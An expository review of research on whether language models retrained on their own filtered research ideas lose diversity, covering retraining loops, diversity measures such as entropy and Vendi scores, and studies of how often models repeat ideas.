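# Loss of research diversity when models train on their own accepted ideas

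## The retraining loop and the argument that it narrows research

Research groups have built systems that automatically test research ideas proposed by large language models. Some of these systems then train the model on its successful ideas, and the retrained model proposes more ideas to test. This repeating cycle is a retraining loop, and each pass through it is a round. The concern is that the model may explore fewer approaches with each round, even as the average score of its ideas rises.

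A research idea names a problem and a method for addressing it. Ideas that share an approach belong to one research direction, such as self-training, in which a model learns from labels it produced itself, or data filtering, which discards poor training examples. Diversity is how widely a set of ideas spreads across directions, not how original each idea is. A model's tail consists of the ideas and directions it rarely produces.

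The loop keeps only ideas that pass a filter. These are called accepted ideas, and they may become training data. The filter can be an experiment's score, a proof checker, a model acting as judge or a panel of human reviewers. Filters that check correctness or measured performance are called verifiers, while judges and reviewers give opinions. Many systems use several filters in a row. The AI Scientist, described in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), first discards any idea too similar to the existing literature, then runs experiments, and finally has a reviewer model grade the manuscript.

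### One round, step by step

In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a loop that tries to improve a program for training a small language model of 124 million parameters. Each training run lasts 25 minutes. The measure of success is the trained model's loss, which is its error in predicting text it has not seen, so lower is better.

The round begins with a prompt that contains the program's code and a request for an improvement. The proposing model, Qwen3-30B, writes some reasoning and then an idea in ordinary English, such as averaging the small model's parameters during training. It does this 128 times from the same prompt. A code-writing model then drafts ten versions of each change, revises any that do not fit the existing program, and submits the first that fits. A computing cluster runs each altered program on eight graphics processors.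 The score is 1 divided by the loss, or zero if the run fails. A score obtained by running the experiment an idea proposes is called an execution reward.

The last step changes the model that proposes ideas. A language model assigns some probability to every text it could write, and therefore to every idea. The training algorithm makes ideas that scored above the batch average more probable and those that scored below it less probable. Because probabilities must add up to one, raising the probability of some ideas lowers that of others. The probabilities of similar ideas also tend to rise together, because they depend on many of the same model parameters. The adjusted model then generates the next 128 ideas.

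The scores in this experiment show how such training can favor ideas that change little. The unmodified program reaches a loss of 3.255 and scores about 0.307. The average score at the start of training was only 0.194, because failed and badly performing runs pulled it down. An idea that runs without error and changes almost nothing therefore scores well above that average, and training makes such ideas more likely. The best idea from a separate search on the same problem cut the loss to 3.141, which scores about 0.318. A real advance therefore adds only 0.011 to the score of a harmless tweak, compared with the 0.307 gained by avoiding a crash.

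### How accepted ideas return to the system

Si and colleagues used reinforcement learning here, which makes a model's higher-scoring outputs more probable. A simpler method is to fine-tune the model on its accepted ideas, which means training it further to reproduce them. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes what it calls a standard way of training agents: generate several attempts at a task, keep those that succeed and fine-tune on them. It lists the waste of failed attempts as a major limitation. Plain fine-tuning also treats a narrow pass and an outstanding success alike, whereas reinforcement learning distinguishes between them and makes low-scoring ideas less probable.

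A system can also leave the model unchanged and add accepted ideas to its prompt, or to a shared archive that later prompts draw from. Si and colleagues also tested this approach, asking for some ideas that combined earlier successes and others that differed from a random sample of past attempts, and shifting toward combination as the search went on. *Beneath the Diff* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies a stricter version. At each step, a model receives the current training program and a summary of the history, and proposes an edit. The system keeps the edit if the score improves by more than a noise threshold and otherwise reverts it. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop that revises the research agent's own code, which controls its search and memory, while the underlying language models stay fixed. Over eight days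 the system accepted seven of 99 proposed rewrites, and each accepted rewrite became the starting point for the next.

The difference affects how easily any narrowing can be reversed. If an archive has steered a model toward a few directions, deleting the archive restores the model's original behavior. After fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, developers need a saved copy of the earlier model to restore that behavior.

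Some systems combine the methods. The algorithm in *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) picks an earlier attempt from an archive, generates a new one from it, scores the new attempt, adds it to the archive and then updates the model's parameters. At the end it returns only the best result. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) uses two models. A compact model learns from the scores which high-level changes to suggest, and a separate model, which does not learn, carries them out.

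### From board games to research

The practice of training a model on its own filtered output draws heavily on game-playing programs. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, named the method expert iteration and tried it on the board game Hex. A neural network plays against itself to produce positions. A tree search, the "expert", simulates thousands of continuations from those positions, and the network, the "apprentice", learns to imitate the moves the search rates highest. The improved network then guides the next search. Starting with no knowledge of good play, their program defeated MoHex 1.0, a former champion. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) describes much the same method in AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength in chess, Go and shogi.

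*Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* (Polu, Han and colleagues, 2022) applied expert iteration to theorem proving. The model wrote proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The system kept the proofs that passed, trained on them and searched again. Over eight further rounds, the share of unseen library theorems that the model proved in a single search rose from 56.3% to 62.6%.

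Research resembles these domains only in part. A Hex program succeeds once it settles on the winning move, but a research program may need many different attempts before anyone knows which one mattered. Research also often lacks an easy way to verify results. *CycleResearcher* (Weng, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes a loop for machine-learning papers that uses a reviewer model as the filter. The writing model produced three papers from the same reference list, then was trained to imitate the highest-scoring one and avoid the lowest-scoring one. To save time, the team had the model invent its experimental results, so the filter could judge only how convincing a paper looked.

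Two developments make wider use of the retraining loop likely. First, automated experiments now supply real scores for some problems, as they did for Si and colleagues, and learned judges offer a substitute where no such score exists. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026), for instance, uses reinforcement learning to train a model to propose ideas with high potential impact, with a training signal drawn from the scientific community's feedback. Second, research agents produce training material as a by-product. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an April 2026 report from the AI company Anthropic on a team of parallel research agents, Wen, Qiu and colleagues note that the agents' logs record every negative result and dead end. They call these logs "directly useful as training data" for later automated researchers. This is a proposal, and in the experiment the agents shared findings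 through a forum instead of training on the logs. Including failures matters because a full log preserves directions that a filter would have discarded.

### A separate worry: scientists who share a chatbot

People who discuss AI and the narrowing of science often mean something other than the retraining loop. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) warns that when many researchers use similar models trained on similar data, their work may come to share the same framings and baselines. That could happen even if no model were ever retrained on the resulting ideas, because the researchers would share a common source of advice.

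The evidence is mixed. Hao, Xu and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, examined 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences and found that those using AI covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics than the rest. But most of the period they studied predates chatbots, and the AI was largely conventional machine learning. Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, compared 2.5 million papers from before and after chatbots arrived in late 2022. They found that topic diversity held steady in physics and mathematics. In computer science it had already been falling for years, and an apparent drop in the biomedical fields came largely from boilerplate text. Neither study measured what happens to a model inside a retraining loop.

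Both concerns apply when AI-written papers enter the training data of later models. Villaescusa-Navarro, Bolliet and colleagues (2025), in *The Denario project*, fear that this feedback could speed a slide into "perpetual normal science", adapting Thomas Kuhn's term for routine work within an accepted framework. They add that better system design and a continued role for human scientists could prevent it.

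### The argument and its weak points

The case that a retraining loop narrows research rests on five premises.

1. A model's ideas concentrate on a few directions before any retraining.
2. A finite sample of ideas misses some rare ones, and a model trained on that sample becomes less likely to propose them.
3. Filters pass ideas from some directions more often than from others.
4. Little enters the loop from outside to restore what it has lost.
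5. Some of the lost directions would have been worth exploring.

The conclusion is that the loop explores fewer directions over successive rounds, and that research relying on it misses discoveries a more varied search would have made. The first four premises concern whether the narrowing happens and lasts. Only the fifth concerns whether it is a loss, so someone could accept the first four without being worried about the narrowing.

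The ideas in Si and colleagues' experiment were concentrated before any training. Of the 128 ideas in a batch, 51 fell under two themes: replacing one normalization layer with another, and averaging parameters over time. But all 128 answered the same prompt, and the model may know many more directions than one prompt brings out. Wen and colleagues found that assigning each agent a different direction kept their agents from clustering around the same ideas.

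The premise about finite samples holds even if the filter is unbiased. *RAG Collapse* (2026) illustrates this with a die. If ten rolls happen to include no 2, and someone reweights the die to match those rolls, a 2 can never come up again. Ten rolls of a fair die miss at least one face about 73% of the time. Sampling drift is a change in the shares of directions caused only by chance, and it contributes to model collapse, the degradation of models trained repeatedly on their own output. Unlike the reweighted die, a neural network can still produce ideas absent from its latest training set. A loop can also train on more than its latest sample. Polu and colleagues restarted from the same base model each round, trained it on proofs from all rounds so far and removed duplicates.

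When the filter itself changes the share of ideas in each research direction, the process is selection. He and colleagues attribute the narrowing they observed to the model's strong existing tendency to adjust the optimizer and learning rate, and to an acceptance rule that amplifies this tendency. Their loop never retrained the model, so sampling drift in its parameters could not be the cause. The obvious reply to concerns about narrowing is that a filter should pass some directions more often than others. If, for example, data filtering works and a rival approach does not, unequal acceptance rates show that the filter is working correctly. This is more credible when the filter uses a measured score than when it relies on a reviewer's opinion.

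The loop's builders decide how closed it is. They can add training data from outside the loop at every round, and Polu and colleagues included human-written proofs throughout. Experiments also add information that no model made up. But an experiment's score measures only how well a proposed idea performed, so it does not supply ideas that nobody proposed.

How much this narrowing harms research depends on the value of the ideas that disappear. Si and colleagues argue that one breakthrough matters more to discovery than a high average, which is a reason to keep exploring unlikely directions. Wen and colleagues go further and find it debatable whether research needs good taste or "just diversity", since elegant ideas can lose to plain ones in practice. A result from Srikanth and colleagues counts against this view. On a weather-forecasting task, two of their improved agents arrived at the same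 family of changes in every run, with nearly identical gains. The results of the original agent and a human-engineered one varied widely, but each matched that better solution in at most one run.

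## What counts as diversity in a set of research ideas

To test whether a retraining loop narrows research, researchers need to measure how varied its ideas are in each round. They use several measures, which can give conflicting results for the same ideas. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) separates diversity into three components. Variety is the number of categories, balance is how evenly items are spread across them, and disparity is how much the categories differ from one another. A loop could keep all its research directions but lose balance because most of its ideas fall into one of them. It could also lose disparity if the directions become more alike, even while ideas stay evenly spread across them.

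### Four common measures

Suppose nine research agents each propose one idea. Five propose data filtering, three propose self-training, and one proposes a new optimizer (the rule that adjusts a model's parameters during training).

The simplest measure is the number of distinct ideas left after removing duplicates. If agents in the same direction propose the same idea, the count here is three. Deciding what counts as a duplicate is harder. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) used an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They compared the lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. They treated pairs above 0.8 as duplicates, a threshold they chose by inspecting examples. The count ignores how evenly the ideas are spread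 across directions, so a 3–3–3 split also gives three. It also tends to grow with the number of ideas, so only samples of equal size can be compared fairly.

Many studies instead average the distance between ideas, which needs no threshold. For n ideas with embeddings e₁ to eₙ, the mean pairwise cosine distance is

D = 2 / (n(n − 1)) × Σ (1 − cos(eᵢ, eⱼ)), summed over all pairs.

If ideas in the same direction had identical embeddings and ideas in different directions had unrelated ones, 23 of the 36 pairs of agents would differ, so D would be 0.64. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (Tang and Yang, 2026) uses this measure to compare agents' ideas with human papers.

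The mean distance between pairs of ideas can rise even as more of the ideas become near-duplicates. In *Measuring Diversity*, Mironov and Prokhorenkova (2024) place 16 points in a square with sides of length 1. When the points are spread across the square, their mean pairwise distance is 0.71. When four points sit on each corner, it is 0.91, the highest possible value, although there are only four distinct positions. Su and colleagues tested 21 embedding-based measures on sets of Wikipedia sentences built to differ in variety, balance or disparity. Mean pairwise distance ranked the sets less accurately than several alternatives, and they advise against using it. But its accuracy varied with the embedding model, and single sentences may behave differently from research proposals.

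Shannon entropy works on categories. If pₖ is the share of ideas in category k, then

H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ.

The nine agents are split across three directions with shares of 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9, which gives an entropy of 1.35 bits. Raising 2 to that power gives about 2.6 effective directions, the number of equally popular directions that would have the same entropy. If each agent had its own direction, the entropy would be 3.17 bits, or nine effective directions. If all nine shared one direction, it would be zero. Entropy reflects both variety and balance but ignores disparity, so three small changes to an optimizer count as much as three unrelated research programs if each has its own category. The result therefore depends on who draws the categories and how finely.

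*The Vendi Score* (2022) measures diversity without categories by computing an entropy from the similarities between items. The score is 1 when all items are identical and n when all n are unrelated, so it can also be read as the effective number of different items in the set. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) uses the score because mean similarity does not directly show how many different hypotheses a set contains. One fault is that the score can fall when an item moves further from the others, as an example from Mironov and Prokhorenkova shows.

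Total variation distance compares a set with a reference, such as published human papers. If qₖ is the reference share of category k, then

TVD = ½ Σ |pₖ − qₖ|.

If human researchers divided equally among the three directions, the agents' distance from them would be 0.22, meaning that two of the nine agents would have to switch direction to match. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (Chen, Zhao and Cohan, 2026) uses this measure alongside entropy. Reversing the agents' split from 5–3–1 to 1–3–5 leaves the entropy at 1.35 bits, but the distance between the old and new sets is 0.44. A loop could therefore change what it studies without becoming narrower. A large distance from human papers also doesn't prove a lack of variety, because a set more evenly spread than the human one would also be distant. Published papers have themselves been selected from a larger set of ideas.

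Mironov and Prokhorenkova set out three requirements for a good diversity measure. It should rise when items move apart, fall when a copy replaces a distinct item, and respond smoothly to small changes. None of the existing measures they examined meets all three. They constructed two that do, but both take too long to compute for practical use. *Geometric Kernel Diversity* (2026) has since proved that its measure meets the requirements when distances are straight-line distances.

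### How well the measures detect a lost tail

By the argument about retraining, rare directions should disappear first, so how a measure responds to their loss matters most. Suppose a model puts 9% of its ideas in each of ten common directions and 1% in each of ten rare ones. The rare directions then vanish, leaving 10% of the ideas in each common direction. The table applies to a large sample in which ideas from the same direction are identical and ideas from different directions are unrelated.

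| Measure | Before the loss | After the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Number of directions | 20 | 10 |
| Effective directions, from entropy | 13.8 | 10 |
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.918 | 0.900 |
| Total variation distance from the original spread | 0 | 0.10 |

Half the directions have gone, but mean pairwise distance has fallen by only 2%, because rare ideas appear in few of the pairs. Mean pairwise distance can drop slightly even when the loss is large. Counting directions shows the loss most clearly if the sample is large enough. In a sample of 100 ideas, a direction with a 1% share fails to appear 37% of the time, so some directions will seem lost when the model can still produce them. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) offers a family of effective numbers with an adjustable setting, and lower settings give rare classes more weight.

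### Paraphrases and repeated methods

Two paraphrases of one method should count as one idea, but embedding similarity does not reliably identify them. Si, Yang and Hashimoto list two proposals, "Quantum Superposition Confidence Prompting" and "Quantum Superposition Prompting", that both ask a model to hold several answers or interpretations at once and estimate its uncertainty from how they are distributed. Their similarity is 0.77, below the 0.8 threshold for duplicates, so both are kept. Two other proposals that both break a question into nested parts and estimate confidence at each level have a similarity of 0.81 and count as duplicates.

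Changing the vocabulary can hide a copied idea. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to search for borrowed methods in 50 AI-written research documents. Researchers who wrote the source papers confirmed that 24% of the documents copied an existing method or borrowed heavily from earlier work. One proposal replaced the original paper's term "weighted adjacency matrix" with "resonance graph", and the rest of the method matched part by part.

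Gupta and Pruthi then tested language models on deliberate paraphrases of published papers. The models recognized about 89% of them when given the original, but only 51% and 69% when they had to find the original through a literature search. Checking for duplicates within a set requires no search, because every candidate is already at hand. But comparing all pairs takes a lot of computation, because 4,000 ideas make about 8 million pairs. The test contained only paraphrases, so it does not measure how often the models would mistake two different methods for the same one.

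Some measures detect close matches between ideas. *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation* (2026) includes the average distance from each idea to its nearest neighbor, which reveals local repetition that an overall average can hide. This measure can exaggerate repetition, since it falls to zero if every idea in a varied set has one exact copy.

Applying one method to ten datasets raises the opposite problem. An embedding may place the ten proposals far apart because their subjects differ, but they share an approach and so belong to one research direction. Labeling problems and methods separately shows this, since the entropy is 3.32 bits over problems and zero over methods. Chen and colleagues similarly give each idea one label for the kind of gap that motivates it and another for the kind of method. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026)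 also relies mainly on categories and uses embeddings as a check, on the grounds that embeddings can confuse wording with meaning.

### Novelty and usefulness

Diversity is separate from novelty, which is how far a single idea departs from earlier work. A set of ideas can have either without the other. For example, a hundred copies of an unprecedented idea are novel but not diverse. *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (2025), a survey, notes that models may produce unique ideas that all cluster in one domain. In a study by Si, Yang and Hashimoto, expert reviewers rated a system's selected ideas as more novel than those of human researchers, yet the system repeated itself heavily as it generated more. Tang and Yang measure the distance between ideas separately from each idea's distance to the papers that prompted it.

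A set of ideas can also be spread out without being usefully varied. Random strings of words score as highly diverse on most measures because they have little in common. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, exclude such output by dividing the number of distinct, valid results by the total number of attempts. They used 108 open-ended programming tasks, where a program was valid if it ran without error and returned a value on every test. Two programs counted as the same if their outputs matched on every test.

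Accounting for quality changed the ranking of models. Measures that ignored quality often showed less diversity in models that developers had tuned toward human preferences. Those models still produced more distinct valid programs per attempt, because they wrote many more valid programs than other models did, even though those programs were less varied. A retraining loop could likewise make a model's ideas less varied overall while increasing the number of different ideas that work.

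Shypula and colleagues also define a pairwise version of their measure, which is easier to inflate because it counts a working program and a broken one as different. Fifty copies of one working program plus 50 broken programs would score about 0.5 out of 1, even though they contain only one useful result.

A quality threshold is especially risky in research because nobody may yet know which ideas are good. If the same filter sets the threshold and selects the training data, ideas it wrongly rejects are never counted, so nobody notices their loss. Measuring diversity before and after filtering guards against this. *Quality-Weighted Vendi Scores And Their Application To Diverse Experimental Design* (2024) builds each item's quality score into the diversity measure instead of applying a threshold.

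### Why variety helps when the best result matters most

Research often rewards the best result among many attempts more than the average one. Suppose each of twenty attempts has a 5% chance of success, independently of the others. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If the attempts instead form four independent groups of five, and each group succeeds or fails together, the chance is 19%. If all twenty succeed or fail together, it is 5%. The expected number of successes is one in all three cases, so a measure of average performance would show no difference between them.

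Running a model many times does not guarantee independent attempts. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) asked GPT-4o for product ideas and found that diversity dropped sharply when each idea came from a separate session. A model cannot avoid repeating earlier answers that it cannot see. Ideas that look different can also fail together if they share a false assumption or a flawed dataset. This calculation depends on whether the failures are independent, which measures of textual difference capture only indirectly.

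The advantage also depends on recognizing the success. Someone who picks one of the twenty results at random has only a 5% chance of finding it. Running every experiment may identify it, but a model that only judges proposals can miss it. For example, Si, Yang and Hashimoto's ranking model picked the accepted paper 71% of the time when given one accepted and one rejected conference submission.

### When concentration is better

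Variety is much less useful when one direction is known to be better. Suppose each attempt at that direction has a 20% chance of success, and each attempt at any other has a 5% chance. Twenty independent attempts at the better direction produce at least one success 99% of the time, compared with 70% for one attempt at each of twenty directions, including the better one.

Variety regains the advantage if attempts at the better direction all succeed or fail together. Their combined chance of success then stays at 20% however many there are, and five independent attempts with a 5% chance each are enough to exceed it. Concentrating on one direction therefore makes most sense when the evidence for it is strong and attempts within it still differ in ways that affect success. Models of how scientists divide their labor address the same trade-off in human communities.

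Better average quality can also improve the best result, especially when there are few attempts. *Learning to Ideate for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model that supplies ideas to a coding agent. On 51 tasks outside the training set, the average score over three runs rose from 53.2 to 58.4, and the best-of-three score from 56.6 to 63.1. Three runs are too few to tell whether the gain would persist over hundreds of attempts, where repetition does more harm.

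### Evidence from MLE-bench

*What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?* (Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2025) tested whether varied ideas improve agents' results on MLE-bench. The benchmark has 75 tasks from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, and awards medals at thresholds based on human scores. The team analyzed about 11,000 runs, using six language models and two types of search software. They measured diversity as the entropy of the model architectures an agent planned to use in the first ideas, at most five, that it drafted for each task.

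Agents with higher entropy won more medals. The correlation was 0.57, or 0.72 when the team scored agents by how close they came to the best human result. But three stronger language models formed one cluster and three weaker ones another, so general ability could explain both the higher entropy and the medals.

The entropy figure also mixes variety within a task with variety across tasks. Five ideas can have at most 2.32 bits of entropy, but agents scored between roughly 2.5 and 4.5 because the measure pools ideas from all the tasks. An agent could score well by choosing one suitable architecture for each task, without trying alternatives. Counting architectures within each task avoids this problem, and the stronger models still show more variety. They tried 3.5 architectures on average among their first five ideas, while the weaker models tried 2.8.

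The team tested for a causal effect by running DeepSeek R1 ten times on each of 22 tasks with each prompt. The normal prompt contained requests for varied ideas of increasing complexity, along with the agent's earlier drafts. The altered prompt replaced those requests with an instruction to propose ideas similar to the earlier ones. With the altered prompt, the share of tasks on which agents tried no more than two architectures rose from about 40% to 70%. The medal rate fell from 45.5% to 38.6% with one type of search software and from 47.0% to 38.6% with the other.

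About half of that decline came from two competitions on converting written text to its spoken form. The low-diversity agents kept trying to use T5, an older language model, and running out of time. Agents with the normal prompt sometimes failed with T5 too, but they had other approaches to fall back on. Variety therefore helped partly by giving agents alternatives when they could not implement an idea. This benefit should shrink as agents get better at coding.

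The altered prompt also removed the instruction to vary complexity, so the experiment did not fully isolate the effect of diversity. The prompt also made agents repeat their earlier ideas regardless of how well those had worked. A retraining loop concentrates on ideas that scored well, which could do less harm or even help. In a separate test, the team varied the model's temperature, which controls how random its word choices are, from 0.05 to 2. More random wording does not necessarily lead an agent to try a different approach, and the medal rate stayed between 44% and 46%.

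## How often models repeat their own research ideas

The argument's first premise is that a model's ideas concentrate on a few directions before any retraining. An early test came from Si, Yang and Hashimoto, who wanted a large pool of proposals from which to pick a few good ones. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from mid-2024, write 4,000 short ideas on each of seven topics, such as prompting methods that make a model's answers more factual. In each prompt, they included ten papers on the topic and the titles of all earlier ideas, and asked the model not to repeat those ideas.

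By the team's 0.8 similarity threshold, only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas (5%) were distinct from earlier ideas on the same topic. Each batch added fewer new ideas than the last, and their total leveled off.

This test may exaggerate the repetition because it compares each new idea with thousands of old ones, and any comparison can produce a false match. Suppose a model never repeated itself, but the embedding wrongly scored one in every 200 pairs of different ideas above the threshold. If these errors were independent, the 1,000th idea would have a 99% chance of at least one false match, and only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas would pass. Real errors probably cluster among ideas on similar subjects, which would reduce the effect. But an error this rare would be easy to miss in the examples the team used to set the threshold. The leveling-off therefore does not prove that the model had run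 out of ideas.

A test that avoids this problem found no such limit. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* collected 200 product ideas from students and measured the distance from each one to GPT-4o's nearest idea. As the model's pool grew from 100 ideas to 1,000, the average distance fell from 0.546 to 0.478 and was still falling. For the student idea that was hardest to match, the distance fell more slowly, from 0.762 to 0.711. Inventing cheap products for students is a less constrained task than inventing prompting methods, so a model may take longer to run out of new ideas.

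### Comparison with human papers

Tang and Yang compared 219,655 AI-generated ideas in 12 scientific fields with human papers to see whether people repeat themselves less than models do, which a count of the models' duplicates can't show. They gave each AI system the titles and abstracts of five related papers and asked for a new idea. Some systems made a single request to a language model, while others used several agents to search the literature, criticize proposals and rank them. A model then summarized the AI ideas and the human papers in the same format to reduce the influence of writing style.

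The mean pairwise distance was 0.554 for AI ideas and 0.599 for human papers in the same research area. This gap of about 8% is small, but it appeared in every field except mathematics, 11 of the 12. In mathematics, AI ideas were slightly more spread out than human papers, though the difference was not statistically significant.

AI ideas also stayed closer to the five papers they started from, at an average distance of 0.322, compared with 0.410 for later human papers that cited at least one of the five. This gap is larger, but the comparison favors the human papers. The researchers who wrote them had read far more than five abstracts, and a paper that cited only one of the five could be mainly about something else.

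The AI ideas varied more in their methods than in their problems. Only 10.5% had a research question that was not in the five starting papers, while 90.4% introduced a new method. Almost all AI ideas in computer science and the natural sciences kept an existing question, but new questions were much more common in sociology and business. Language models judged whether the questions and methods were new, and three of them agreed on about three-quarters of the ideas they checked. The analysis covered only AI ideas, so it does not show how often human researchers change the question.

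Four of the five language models in the experiment were small, with 8 to 35 billion parameters. The fifth, GPT-5.4, accounted for only about 1% of the runs.

### The same kinds of idea

Embedding distances show that AI ideas are similar but not what they have in common. To examine this, Chen and colleagues sorted ideas into types. They took 11,683 published papers from machine learning and the natural sciences, extracted the main idea of each and identified four to eight earlier works behind it. They then gave nine models the titles and abstracts of those earlier works and had them propose their own ideas. Another model assigned each idea one of seven types of motivation and one of seven types of method. On a test set, its labels closely matched those of two of the researchers.

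Depending on the model, 47.1% to 64.2% of ideas had a "bridge" motivation, which presents a gap between separate bodies of work as the problem to solve, compared with 12.1% of human ideas. Methods that combine or unify existing approaches were also more common in model ideas (22.5% to 38.7%) than in human ideas (5.1%).

The table shows normalized entropy, which is 1 when ideas are spread evenly over all seven types. The effective number of types, calculated from the entropy, is in parentheses.

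| Source | Entropy of motivations | Entropy of methods |
|---|---|---|
| Human papers | 0.926 (6.1) | 0.920 (6.0) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.758 (4.4) | 0.874 (5.5) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.737 (4.2) | 0.879 (5.5) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.683 (3.8) | 0.845 (5.2) |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.658 (3.6) | 0.734 (4.2) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.642 (3.5) | 0.828 (5.0) |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.640 (3.5) | 0.745 (4.3) |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.598 (3.2) | 0.723 (4.1) |
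| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.568 (3.0) | 0.814 (4.9) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.550 (2.9) | 0.735 (4.2) |

The gap is much wider for motivations than for methods. Two of the models, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, often repeated the same formula. When the team reduced each idea to one sentence, the main verb was "integrate" in 34.2% of these models' ideas and 2.4% of the human ones. Replacing a particular component was the main action in 9.1% of the human ideas and 0.9% of the models'.

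This narrowness is hard to notice in a single proposal. The labeling model rated Claude Sonnet 4.6's ideas as slightly more specific and less formulaic than the human ones, but as a group they had only 4.2 effective types of motivation, compared with 6.1 for the human ideas.

The task probably encouraged bridging. Each model was told to find gaps across several papers shown together, whereas the human authors had no such instruction. Chen and colleagues report that rewording the prompt made little difference, and that replacing the abstracts with summaries of the full papers moved the two models they tested further from the human pattern. But in all these variations, the models still had to read a handful of papers and find what the papers lacked.

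The types are also much broader than research directions. A thousand bridging ideas could each connect a different pair of fields. The results are therefore better evidence that models frame their ideas similarly than that they work on few subjects.

### Hypotheses that models leave out

A model can also neglect one kind of idea almost entirely. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied null hypotheses, which predict that one thing has no effect on another. They removed the hypotheses from recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, then gave 26 models the background and the unsolved puzzle and asked for hypotheses. Human authors rarely proposed null hypotheses, but every model proposed them even less often, including two research systems that could search the web.

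Bao and colleagues suggest that the models learned this pattern from the scientific literature. Researchers often leave null results unpublished, so the training data contains few examples of them. If so, sampling more ideas from the same model would add few of the missing ones.

The team also asked the preprints' authors to rate the AI-generated hypotheses, and 6,749 did. They were more willing to adopt an idea that resembled their own, even after the analysis accounted for how novel, feasible and likely to be true they thought it was. They rated such ideas as less novel but more likely to be true. This preference may reflect a bias toward the familiar. It may also arise because the scientists had already tested their own hypotheses, which gave them unusually good evidence about similar ideas. In either case, judging models by what scientists would adopt favors ideas that someone has already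 had.

### Different models give similar answers

Switching between models adds little variety if they all tend to produce the same ideas. Bao and colleagues found that conventional chat models proposed similar hypotheses for the same paper, and that models from the same company were no more alike than models from different ones. Chen and colleagues found that ideas from Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash had an average similarity of 0.83 when both were given the same papers. Their ideas were less similar to the corresponding human ideas, at 0.72 and 0.78.

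The best-known study of how often models repeat themselves tested general open-ended requests rather than research ideas. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) gave 25 models 100 requests, such as writing a metaphor about time or a motto for a social media page. Each model answered each request 50 times. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers was above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and two Qwen models wrote the same motto word for word.

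*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that these scores need a better point of comparison. Jiang and colleagues had used the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which is only about 0.1. Two answers to the same request share a topic, format and vocabulary even when they express different ideas, as when one metaphor compares time to a river and another compares it to a thief. Schaeffer and colleagues found that such pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and that between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8.

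Some repetition remains after this correction. Pairs of answers in the original data exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs known to express different ideas. Neither team had human answers to compare with. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some online but suspected that chatbots had written most of them.

Schaeffer and colleagues also compared the content of the answers directly. They asked 15 recent models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI for metaphors about time and had a language model label what each of the 750 answers compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them. The answers contained 37 different comparisons in total, but 26 of these appeared only when a model listed several metaphors. The models could produce alternatives to the river but rarely chose them when giving one answer. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so without human answers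 it is unclear how unusual this concentration is.

Poems written by models show the same pattern on a larger scale. For *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) generated 1.1 million poems with 16 models. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems, yet even the model weakest at rhyming used nearly 3,800 different rhyming words. If research ideas follow this pattern, a model can produce many rare ideas that seldom appear in short runs.

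### Why models repeat themselves

Developers first train a language model to predict a large body of text, which produces a base model. They then train it to give useful answers, often guided by human preferences, in a stage called post-training. According to the literature review in *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026), researchers most consistently identify post-training as the main cause of repetitive output.

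The mathematics of preference training shows how this can happen. A reward model, which learns to predict human ratings, gives each answer a score r. In a common form of the training, the ideal result makes the probability of each answer proportional to

p₀ × exp(r / β),

where p₀ is its probability before the training and β controls how far the model may move from its earlier behavior. Suppose two research ideas start out equally likely, β is 0.1, and one scores 0.3 higher. The higher-scoring idea becomes exp(3), or about 20, times as likely as the other. A slight preference can therefore remove most of the variety.

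The difference in scores may not reflect a real preference. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and compared them with scores from reward models. The scores agreed less well with the ratings on answers that people rated as similar in quality. If a reward model gives different scores to two ideas that people like equally, training will still push the model toward the higher-scoring one.

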